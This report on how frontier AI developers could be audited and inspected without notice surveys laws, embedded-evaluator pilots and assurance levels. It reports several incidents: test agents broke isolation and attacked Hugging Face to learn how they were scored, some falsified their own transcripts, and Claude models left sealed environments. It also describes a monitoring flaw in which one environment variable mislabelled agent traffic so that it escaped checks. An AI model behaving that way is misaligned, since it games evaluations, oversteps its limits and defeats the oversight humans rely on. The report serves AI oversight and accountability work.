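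The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is using its compulsory powers in an inquiry into AI developers. It can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and ask a court to enforce the demand. The recipient gets a deadline to reply and can petition the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand. The agency's 1914 founding statute also gives it access "at all reasonable times" to the documents of a company under investigation, but the Supreme Court read that power narrowly in *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924) to prevent what it called fishing expeditions.

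A written demand gives notice, but it also makes hiding evidence riskier, because someone who destroys records after receiving one can be prosecuted for obstruction. In the notice model, the demand leaves $c$ unchanged but makes it riskier to use the notice period to hide evidence. The threat of prosecution works best when other people have copies of the records, and badly when the only record is a log that its owner can plausibly say the company deletes every month.

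State laws mostly require developers to report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives state officials no right to inspect developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

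Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, under SB 315. An outside auditor can compare a developer's conduct with its promises, but the developer will know roughly when to prepare for an annual audit. In California, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. The 2025 version of SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and would give certified developers some protection in court. Neither version included a right to visit a developer unannounced.

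### Britain and South Korea

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tested many leading models before release, but it has no statutory right to see them. Like CAISI, it depends on agreements with developers, who can decline without breaking any law.

Article 40 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry send officials into a company's place of business to examine its books, documents and other materials. They can do this only if there is a suspected breach or a complaint, so it is an investigation power as this report uses the term. Korea's general law on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' written notice, but officials can visit unannounced if a warning could lead to the destruction of evidence.

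The act's weakness is its small penalty. Administrative fines are capped at 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. With $F$ that small, even a perfect inspection would do little to deter a large developer, unless the ministry's orders to correct or stop an activity had more effect than the fine.

| Regime | Entry | Notice | Scope | Independence | Consequence |
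|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | None | Written request with a deadline | Documents, code, weights, hosting infrastructure | Commission staff or experts it appoints | Fines up to 3% of turnover, restriction, recall |
| EU, a developer's own AI systems | Yes, within the EU | None needed for the company | Records, data and staff, on the stated subject | Commission staff or experts it appoints | Police help, fines, withdrawal |
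| EU national authorities, other AI systems | Yes | None needed | Products, premises, evidence | National officials | Penalties, withdrawal |
| US, CAISI | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | Government staff | None in law |
| US, Federal Trade Commission | No general right | Date for reply | Documents, answers, testimony | Federal agency | Court enforcement |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE | None | Does not arise | Frameworks and incident reports | The developer writes the reports | Civil penalties |
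| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | None for officials | Annual cycle | Independent audit | Third-party auditor | State enforcement |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | Government staff | None in law |
| South Korea | Yes, on suspicion or complaint | Usually seven days, with an exception | Books, documents, other materials | Ministry officials | Corrective orders, small fines |

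### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It was still a bill in October. It sorts developers by size and gives the larger ones more duties.

A developer counts as "large" if it has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. The auditor would get "timely access" to records, staff and systems, but the developer could restrict note-taking and copying and insist that the auditor read documents on its premises. These limits resemble the managed access of a chemical weapons inspection, and an auditor who can't copy a log will find it hard to prove later that somebody changed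 it.

A "very large" developer, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The IVO assesses the developer continuously and reports at least every six months. It judges whether the developer's promises are good enough, whereas the annual auditor checks whether the developer keeps them. The IVO sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it. The assessment also covers models that the developer uses only internally.

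The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, which accompanies the bill, describes the IVO's access to unredacted materials as available "at any time". The bill itself provides "timely access upon request", so a developer could delay access for days and argue that it was still timely. The phrase "at any time" does appear in the bill, in a clause that lets the under secretary order an extra assessment, for example after a safety incident. That clause governs when the government may order an assessment, and the developer would presumably hear of the order before the assessors arrived.

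Neither the bill's audit and verification sections nor the summary of the whole bill mentions a right for government officials to enter a site, or for anyone to visit without notice. The under secretary can see the IVO's full report and supporting materials, but would have no inspectors to check them against the site. Regulation might partly fix this, because the under secretary sets minimum requirements for assessments and could try to define "timely" in hours.

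A developer could be fined up to $1 million per violation for each day of delay. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, or about $137 million a day, the maximum fine for one violation would be about 0.7% of daily revenue. By comparison, the European Commission's daily penalties for resisting a dawn raid can reach 5% of daily revenue. However, the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report, and a developer might mind that more than the fine.

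The bill's strongest power lets the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and each day of violation can cost $10 million. The developer can demand a hearing at which the secretary has to justify the order. Supporters can fairly say that few existing laws let an American official act so quickly, and that the bill limits the power carefully.

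But the secretary needs facts to make such a finding, and most would come from the developer or the IVO it retains. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. The IVO has 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a worried employee might come forward. If none of them notices and reports a danger, the government might not know that it should use its power to stop a model.

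The IVO also passes a developer only if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could disagree about that after seeing the same evidence, and a surprise visit wouldn't settle it. Surprise is more useful for the audit, where the auditor checks specific promises, such as whether a safety test took place before a release, but the bill leaves the audit on a yearly cycle.

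Another objection is that the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on frontier developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Developers would gain one set of rules instead of several, but a state could no longer experiment with stricter audits, including unannounced ones, if the federal version proved weak.

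### Government examiners in place of private ones

ARI's August 2026 blueprint assumes that no healthy market for private verifiers exists yet, so it would use government examiners from the beginning. They would test models and inspect safety practices at every developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least $10^{26}$ operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. The blueprint models a dedicated team on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks.

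Private verifiers could join later, after an official had certified that enough capable ones existed. In the first phase, the government would do every examination. In the second, the developer would also choose an accredited verifier for each type of risk. In the third, two verifiers would do most of the examinations, and the government would assign one of them. The government would still do a share of examinations in every field, partly so that its staff could recognize poor work by private verifiers. Only the government would decide whether a developer's framework was adequate.

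ARI particularly opposes legal protection for private verifiers whose work the public has to rely on. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed IVOs immunity from claims over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. ARI would allow limited protection while government examiners did the same checks, and reduce it as private examinations replaced theirs. That sequence makes sense because government examiners could catch a verifier's early mistakes.

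ARI concedes that the government probably couldn't keep examining every developer continuously as their number grew, although it expects the problem to be the volume of work, not a lack of skill. A public inspectorate could also be gradually weakened, as the Energy Department's inspectors and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have been. The scheme sets no minimum for the government's permanent share of examinations, so a later administration could cut it to almost nothing. The scheme would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. ARI presents the expiry date as a limit on government power, but it would also give developers a set date by which to lobby against renewal.

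The blueprint contains no right of unannounced entry either. Its "principal assurance mechanism" is scheduled review, on dates the developer would know, and a safety incident or a whistleblower can trigger an additional "for-cause" examination. Examiners working inside the developer every day, as they do at large banks, might partly make up for the lack of surprise inspections, but ARI doesn't specify that arrangement.

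Random checks would be well suited to the plan's quarterly filings, in which developers would report how far AI systems had taken over their research, including the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a human had reviewed. Developers would also have to report any material change within four business days. These filings resemble the IAEA's "mailbox" for nuclear fuel plants. An examiner could pick a past week at random and compare the filed figures with the original logs, which could expose a false report long after it was filed. ARI provides for examinations when a filing looks suspicious, but a developer that falsifies its figures will presumably try to make them look ordinary.

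## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies by agreement

In 2026, while legislators argued over who should examine AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let researchers from other organisations work in their offices with access to internal systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment. By late November evaluators had finished three, and the two companies had announced five more. Each company had a say in the dates, the people involved and the questions.

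### One evaluator at Anthropic

In the first assessment, in March 2026, David Rein spent three weeks red-teaming (looking for ways to defeat) part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Rein works for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions. He wrote a 26-page report for the company, and some of his METR colleagues saw a redacted copy.

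Rein found gaps in the monitoring that Anthropic hadn't known about, as he and a colleague later did at OpenAI. Anthropic fixed some of them quickly, one within a day, which shows an advantage of having the evaluator work near the engineers. METR published a short account that month and fuller findings in May. But one person looking at part of one system for three weeks can't say much about the rest of a company.

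### Six days on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Many of the agents had tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to complete honestly.

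The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. METR had just published a list of what such an investigation should cover and acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported. OpenAI first planned on two days but later invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days.

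On 29 July, the day the first visit began, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions on METR's list, such as which models took part and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether the breach was part of a pattern.

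The last exclusion looks like a significant limitation in hindsight. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure of 80 is an allegation, but the investigators had no mandate to check claims like it.

The evaluators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they couldn't search the company's infrastructure themselves or question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test whether the behaviour would recur.

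Audit designers can learn most from how the investigators handled the records. For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out in a draft that the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196. To test the enlarged collection, they picked 100 message board posts at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated from this that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

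Comparing records is a practical way to address what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem, because one record can show what is missing from another. It works less well when the same company supplies both. The agents also complicated the comparison here, since some had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and the investigators couldn't rule out that others had altered logs without leaving a trace.

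There was also far too much to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They warned that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for the work and took no other payment.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could say whether the redactions mattered. They stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where the report said so. They also said they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone in after the next incident, a concern that inspectors with a right of entry don't have. This worry affected some of the investigators' choices in drafting and editing, although they stood by their conclusions.

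Even so, the public had a detailed independent account on 26 August, ten days after the last visit. OpenAI also published a report, partly informed by the independent one. Without the inquiry, outsiders would have had to rely on OpenAI's report and what Hugging Face could see from its side.

### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

A second assessment was already under way at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, Rein and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research stress-tested the company's internal monitoring. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they had access to the codebase, the monitors' configuration and internal documentation, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They assessed the system as it stood on or before the day they arrived, so improvements made during the visit did not count, though OpenAI could still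 have made some beforehand.

The broadcaster CNA reported that both men had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. These rules protect secrets, but escorts also let the company see whom the evaluators talk to.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended, and this time the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. A company has good reason not to publish the weaknesses of a monitoring system it still uses, but this doesn't explain why the evaluators couldn't say that something was missing. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes, so although the exercise probably made OpenAI safer, outsiders have little way of knowing by how much.

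| | METR at Anthropic | Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI | METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Three weeks | Six days in three visits | Three weeks |
| Staff | One | Three | Two |
| Systems | Part of the monitoring and security systems | Messages and about 1,300 transcripts, but not the main model | Code, monitor configuration, documents |
| Interviews | Staff available for questions | Nine researchers | About a dozen researchers and engineers |
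| Redaction | Redacted copy for some METR staff | By OpenAI; evaluators could say if it mattered | By OpenAI; evaluators couldn't disclose it |
| Payment | None, by METR policy | None, apart from computing credits | None to METR, by its policy |
| Who set the dates | Arranged with Anthropic | OpenAI, by invitation | Arranged with OpenAI |

### The September pledges and Accenture

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would verify that it followed its stated safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing their companies to anything.

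Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, with its AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluators are to observe training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. As described, this is the broadest access any developer has offered. A large firm can also supply more people than a nonprofit.

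Accenture's independence is harder to defend. Anthropic will pay it directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the press releases did not mention the possible conflict of interest and that Anthropic didn't respond to its request for comment. The ILO's labour convention would bar an inspector from having such an interest in a business she supervises. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for funding, access and reporting are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their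 own work. METR is meanwhile investigating incidents in which Claude models left sealed test environments and got into other organisations' systems.

Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*, so it can afford to work without fees. But it needs developers to show it unreleased models and to give it free computing power, and it has disclosed that this "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

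The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has tried to make such conditions visible. Several evaluators have adopted its standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions and includes questions about conflicts of interest and the terms of the work. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, used the standard to disclose that OpenAI had agreed to five days for its Astra model and that SecureBio ended up with four. The three finished embedded assessments also took fewer than 20 business days, although their aims differed from those of a pre-release model test.

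Outside evaluators often learn only 10 to 14 days before a public release that they can test a model, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research. This short notice favors the company being examined, whereas short notice normally favors the inspectors.

### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Their pledges included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Six leading companies have now publicly accepted that their own assurances about safety aren't enough, and a company that refuses all outside assessment will have to explain why.

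The accord is voluntary, and the word "or" in the pledge means a company could keep it by hiring only an evaluator, without anyone auditing whether the company had kept the promises in its safety framework. The pledge also doesn't mention employee-like access, so it commits companies to less than Altman had offered 17 days earlier.

### Leaks to rivals and three dismissals

Developers worry that an evaluator might carry their methods to a competitor. Evaluators work in a small specialist field, many work with several companies, and one could pass on a valuable training technique from memory. Information could also be stolen from evaluators by outsiders. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising evaluators, limiting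 what they take off site, and imposing a waiting period before they join a rival. Those precautions would protect a developer well enough without narrowing what evaluators may examine.

The rules for the company's own staff are less clear. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (relayed in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). They were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry.

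OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had handled sensitive information outside approved procedures, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The researchers gave their account on 8 October. Korbak wrote that his job had been to communicate with METR, and that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he did it. He believed the real reason was his warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Wang's warning that anyone who worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why".

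OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' open letter described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

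Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right, because the company hasn't said what information the three shared or with whom. It may be keeping quiet for ordinary employment privacy reasons. But the effect on future assessments doesn't depend much on which account is right, because an engineer who can't tell which conversation with METR led to Korbak losing his job will probably say less to the next evaluator.

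### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced its outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of them will mainly study alignment, meaning whether models act as their developers intend.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. A broader second look at the monitoring system depends on further negotiation.

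Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls, and whether anyone would notice. UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

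Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to judge alignment after training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious omission because the Hugging Face breach mainly involved one of those models. However, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings and can hear complaints directly.

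Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so the work, though useful, is closer to consulting than to outside scrutiny.

| | Accenture at Anthropic | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Intended as ongoing | First phase covers one training run | Four months | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
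| Staff | Team led by Faculty | Unclear | Six | Approved by OpenAI | Unclear |
| Systems | Comparable to an employee's access | Checkpoints and records of that run | Code, data and checkpoints for agreed claims | A few models, selected tests, past transcripts | Model internals |
| Interviews | Staff | Unclear | Employees OpenAI selects | Researchers OpenAI provides | Unclear |
| Redaction | Unclear | Confidential material | Confidential material, with a right to explain the effect | Non-public material, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential material |
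| Payment | From Anthropic | None, by METR policy | Unclear | None | Unclear |
| Who set the dates | Arranged with Anthropic | Arranged with OpenAI | Arranged with OpenAI, no start date announced | Arranged with OpenAI | Arranged with OpenAI |

### How far this is from an employee's access

Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. An OpenAI employee can read colleagues' discussions on Slack, the company's messaging system, and ask them questions in person. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors gets Slack and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

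That rule is probably the worst of the November terms. Fear of their managers kept miners at Upper Big Branch from using even an anonymous hotline. Six weeks after OpenAI dismissed three people over their dealings with outsiders, a worried engineer there would have to tell the company she wanted to talk before she could say anything of substance.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo verifies it independently. This rule is easier to defend, since an engineer may misremember or speak imprecisely. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

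The newsletter thezvi welcomed the agreements as credible work that nobody had forced on OpenAI, but objected that none of them includes a check on whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the strongest criticism, because that check would make the work an audit. It was also the purpose Amodei had given for embedded evaluators. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, points out that OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

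OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The announcement links the programme to the White House Accord, and the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord.

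OpenAI's reply is reasonable for a first attempt, and six people for four months is much more than three people for six days. But the reply doesn't address the complaint that Altman had promised something else. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a follow-up in early 2027 with about eight weeks of broader access, which will be an early test of whether the relationships deepen.

### Could any evaluator arrive unannounced?

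None of the evaluators in the three finished assessments could choose a date alone, and nothing in the published terms of the new assessments suggests that their evaluators can. OpenAI's security rules would make surprise visits difficult anyway, because a company that vets evaluators, issues their laptops and escorts them has to know who is coming and when. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits among the possible arrangements, but no developer has agreed to them.

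Evaluators can still surprise a company with what they ask for after they arrive, and METR's work on the large training run does this to some extent. OpenAI can't rehearse a run that has already happened, and choosing the largest run is neutral, much like a labour inspectorate's lottery. METR can then sample the run's records according to its own priorities. The main risk is that OpenAI still controls the originals, so METR will need something like the 100-message test to check whether the sample it receives is complete.

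## How a no-notice audit of a frontier AI developer could work

An unannounced visit to an AI developer achieves little unless the inspector can look inside its systems at once and tell whether they have changed since the day before. She can see the drums and fans at the varnish factory once she is through the gate, but she can't see an AI developer's code, logs or checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in its training) by walking through its office. They are stored on machines that may be in another state and belong to a cloud company, and someone with the right password can change many of the files while she is still signing in.

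### What a developer can change before the auditor looks

Surprise helps an audit only with evidence that the company could alter if it were given notice. The times below are rough guesses, since nobody seems to have measured them.

| What the auditor checks | Time to alter it convincingly | What surprise adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' permissions, monitor settings, dashboards | Minutes | A great deal, if she sees them before word spreads |
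| What staff say happened | Hours to days | A fair amount |
| Training records and logs | Seconds to delete, days or weeks to forge | Some, though an outside copy adds more |
| Chips and buildings | Weeks or months | Little |

Charnock and colleagues report that during METR's three weeks at Anthropic, changing a single environment variable (a value that a program reads when it starts) was enough to mislabel an agent's traffic, which made the monitoring system much less likely to check it. This flaw was unintentional, but a developer that monitored only half its agents to save money could presumably switch on monitoring for the rest just as easily on the morning of a visit.

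Forging a training record is harder than deleting one, because a large training run also leaves traces in the job scheduler, the cloud bill and the engineers' messages, and a forger has to make them all agree. A developer's own models might shorten that work considerably, which is a reason not to rely on the difficulty for long. Chips are much harder to hide than records. A company can switch off a cluster in minutes but needs lorries to remove it, so an inspector loses very little by announcing a data centre visit a day or two ahead.

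### Choosing when to look

Charnock and colleagues, mostly at the research centre GovAI, describe four ways of timing an embedded assessment. An ad hoc assessment happens when the developer agrees to one, which makes it easy to arrange, but a developer may be keener to invite evaluators when it expects a good result. Periodic assessments follow a fixed schedule, for example every three months, so evaluators can compare results over time, but the developer can prepare for each one. Event-based assessments follow a trigger agreed in advance, such as a serious incident or a jump in a model's abilities. Most triggers are visible only inside the company, so this works only if the company reports them. Unannounced assessments are randomised spot checks. The developer knows that one may come within an agreed period, but not when.

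Charnock and colleagues see the appeal of spot checks but have several doubts. The developer may need time to vet the evaluators, prepare laptops and arrange supervision. It might have to free up staff at short notice, or even pause a large training run, and it may refuse to agree to such checks. Surprise also adds little where the evidence is hard to manipulate.

The last doubt is justified, and it matches the bottom row of the table. The doubts about preparation are weaker than they look, because a developer can vet a pool of auditors and issue their laptops months ahead. An auditor can also read a training run's logs without stopping the run. As long as audits are voluntary, the developer's unwillingness remains a real obstacle to getting the power to audit without notice, but it is not a reason to leave that power unused once it exists.

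They prefer continuous assessment, in which evaluators stay at the developer for the long term. Models, tools and monitoring change so fast that a periodic report may be out of date soon after it appears. Anthropic, for instance, has said that it occasionally updates the filters in its monitoring pipeline without testing how much harmful behaviour the new version misses. An evaluator who is there every week might notice an untested update that a quarterly visitor would probably miss.

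That argument seems sound to me, but a resident evaluator can't read everything either. If she reviews the same dashboard every Monday, the company knows what to keep in order, so she needs to pick what she examines at random. She may also grow too familiar with the staff, and Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues based elsewhere periodically review her findings. Combining the two approaches would be better than using either alone. Resident evaluators could follow changes from week to week, and outsiders who don't work alongside the staff could arrive on random days to draw their own sample.

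### Four levels of assurance

How thorough an audit needs to be depends on how much dishonesty it has to withstand. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, and at the lower levels the auditor takes more of what the company says on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. The last column shows their view in January 2026.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What it can catch | What it would miss | When feasible |
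|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, \$300,000–\$600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months, \$1 million or more | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
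| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even fairly small hidden runs | Evasion techniques that no one has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels depend on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

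Surprise visits appear only at the fourth level, which they judge infeasible today. This level includes short-notice building inspections, regular unannounced inspections, several audit teams that share no dependencies, and rewards for employees who reveal computing power the company hasn't accounted for. Inspectors would also destroy hardware samples to look for tampering. The aim is assurance strong enough for a treaty between the United States and China.

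Unannounced audits need not wait until 2027. The hard parts of the fourth level are technical, such as hardware that can prove what it has computed, and a visit on a random date requires none of them. At the second level, auditors already get samples of training logs and records of how the company allocated its computing power, but they have to assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. If the auditors draw the sample themselves, they no longer need the first assumption, and an unexpected date makes them less dependent on the second. An audit could therefore add level four's surprise visits to level two, probably at a modest extra cost.

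### How much access the auditor needs

Developers resist deep access most of all, so it is worth knowing what it buys. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this for three simulated audits. In each, they trained a small neural network to act as the auditor and varied how far it could see into the model, how many queries it got and how large it was. (By "compute" they mean the last of these.)

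In the first task, the auditor estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. A larger auditor reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by roughly as much once the auditor was fairly large. Deeper access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

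The second task is closer to what a suspicious auditor worries about. The developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to detect these substitutions. Goyal and colleagues scored detection by the chance that the auditor ranks a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the final answer scored about 0.5 however many queries it made. Access to the number behind the answer raised the score by 0.08. Adding the model's layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05.

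The third task, run on four language models with up to 72 billion parameters, was to judge whether a reply was a lie. Access to one internal layer raised the auditor's score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. The auditor scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 transcripts and no layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it scored 0.98.

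Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor and a developer can sometimes trade one resource for another, but this holds much better for the first task than for the others. More seriously, the lie detector's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies it hadn't trained on, and giving it more data often made this worse. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, so the exact numbers won't transfer to a frontier model.

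The pattern in these three tasks is useful for planning a search through a company's logs, though none of them is such a search. To learn how often staff break a rule, an auditor mainly needs many records and the time to read them. She needs access to the model's internals only if she has to judge whether the model is deceiving someone, or whether the developer is passing off one model's answers as another's. The audit below addresses the first, simpler kind of question, so the developer can avoid its most sensitive disclosures.

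### Preparing an audit without fixing its date

Suppose a developer has publicly promised to monitor every run of an internal AI agent that can access model weights, and to have a person review every serious alert within 24 hours. The auditors want to know whether the developer keeps both promises.

Months before any inspection, the developer vets 12 auditors, any four of whom may turn up. It sets aside a lockable room with its own computers and gives the auditors standing read-only accounts for the agent logs, alert queues, permission settings and computing records. Banks must provide a similar room, and read-only access to the relevant systems, for on-site inspectors from the European Central Bank. The auditors' accounts can't open the model weights, which nobody needs for this question.

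A security team will object to standing accounts, with some justification. Stolen credentials are among the most common ways attackers break into organisations, and a leaked key can remain valid for months. The accounts should therefore work only on the computers in that room, and only when an auditor is present with a physical key. The team will also reasonably want a log of every file the auditors open, but anyone who reads it during the audit learns where they are looking. An outside party could hold the log until the audit ends, releasing it earlier only if there are signs of a theft.

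The most important preparation is to make any tampering with the records detectable. Every night, the developer's systems calculate a fingerprint of each new log record, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the record. The developer sends the fingerprints and the number of records to an outside register. As long as the developer adds some random characters to each record first, the fingerprints reveal nothing useful about the contents, including trade secrets. A record that somebody later rewrites won't match its fingerprint, and the count will be short if any are deleted.

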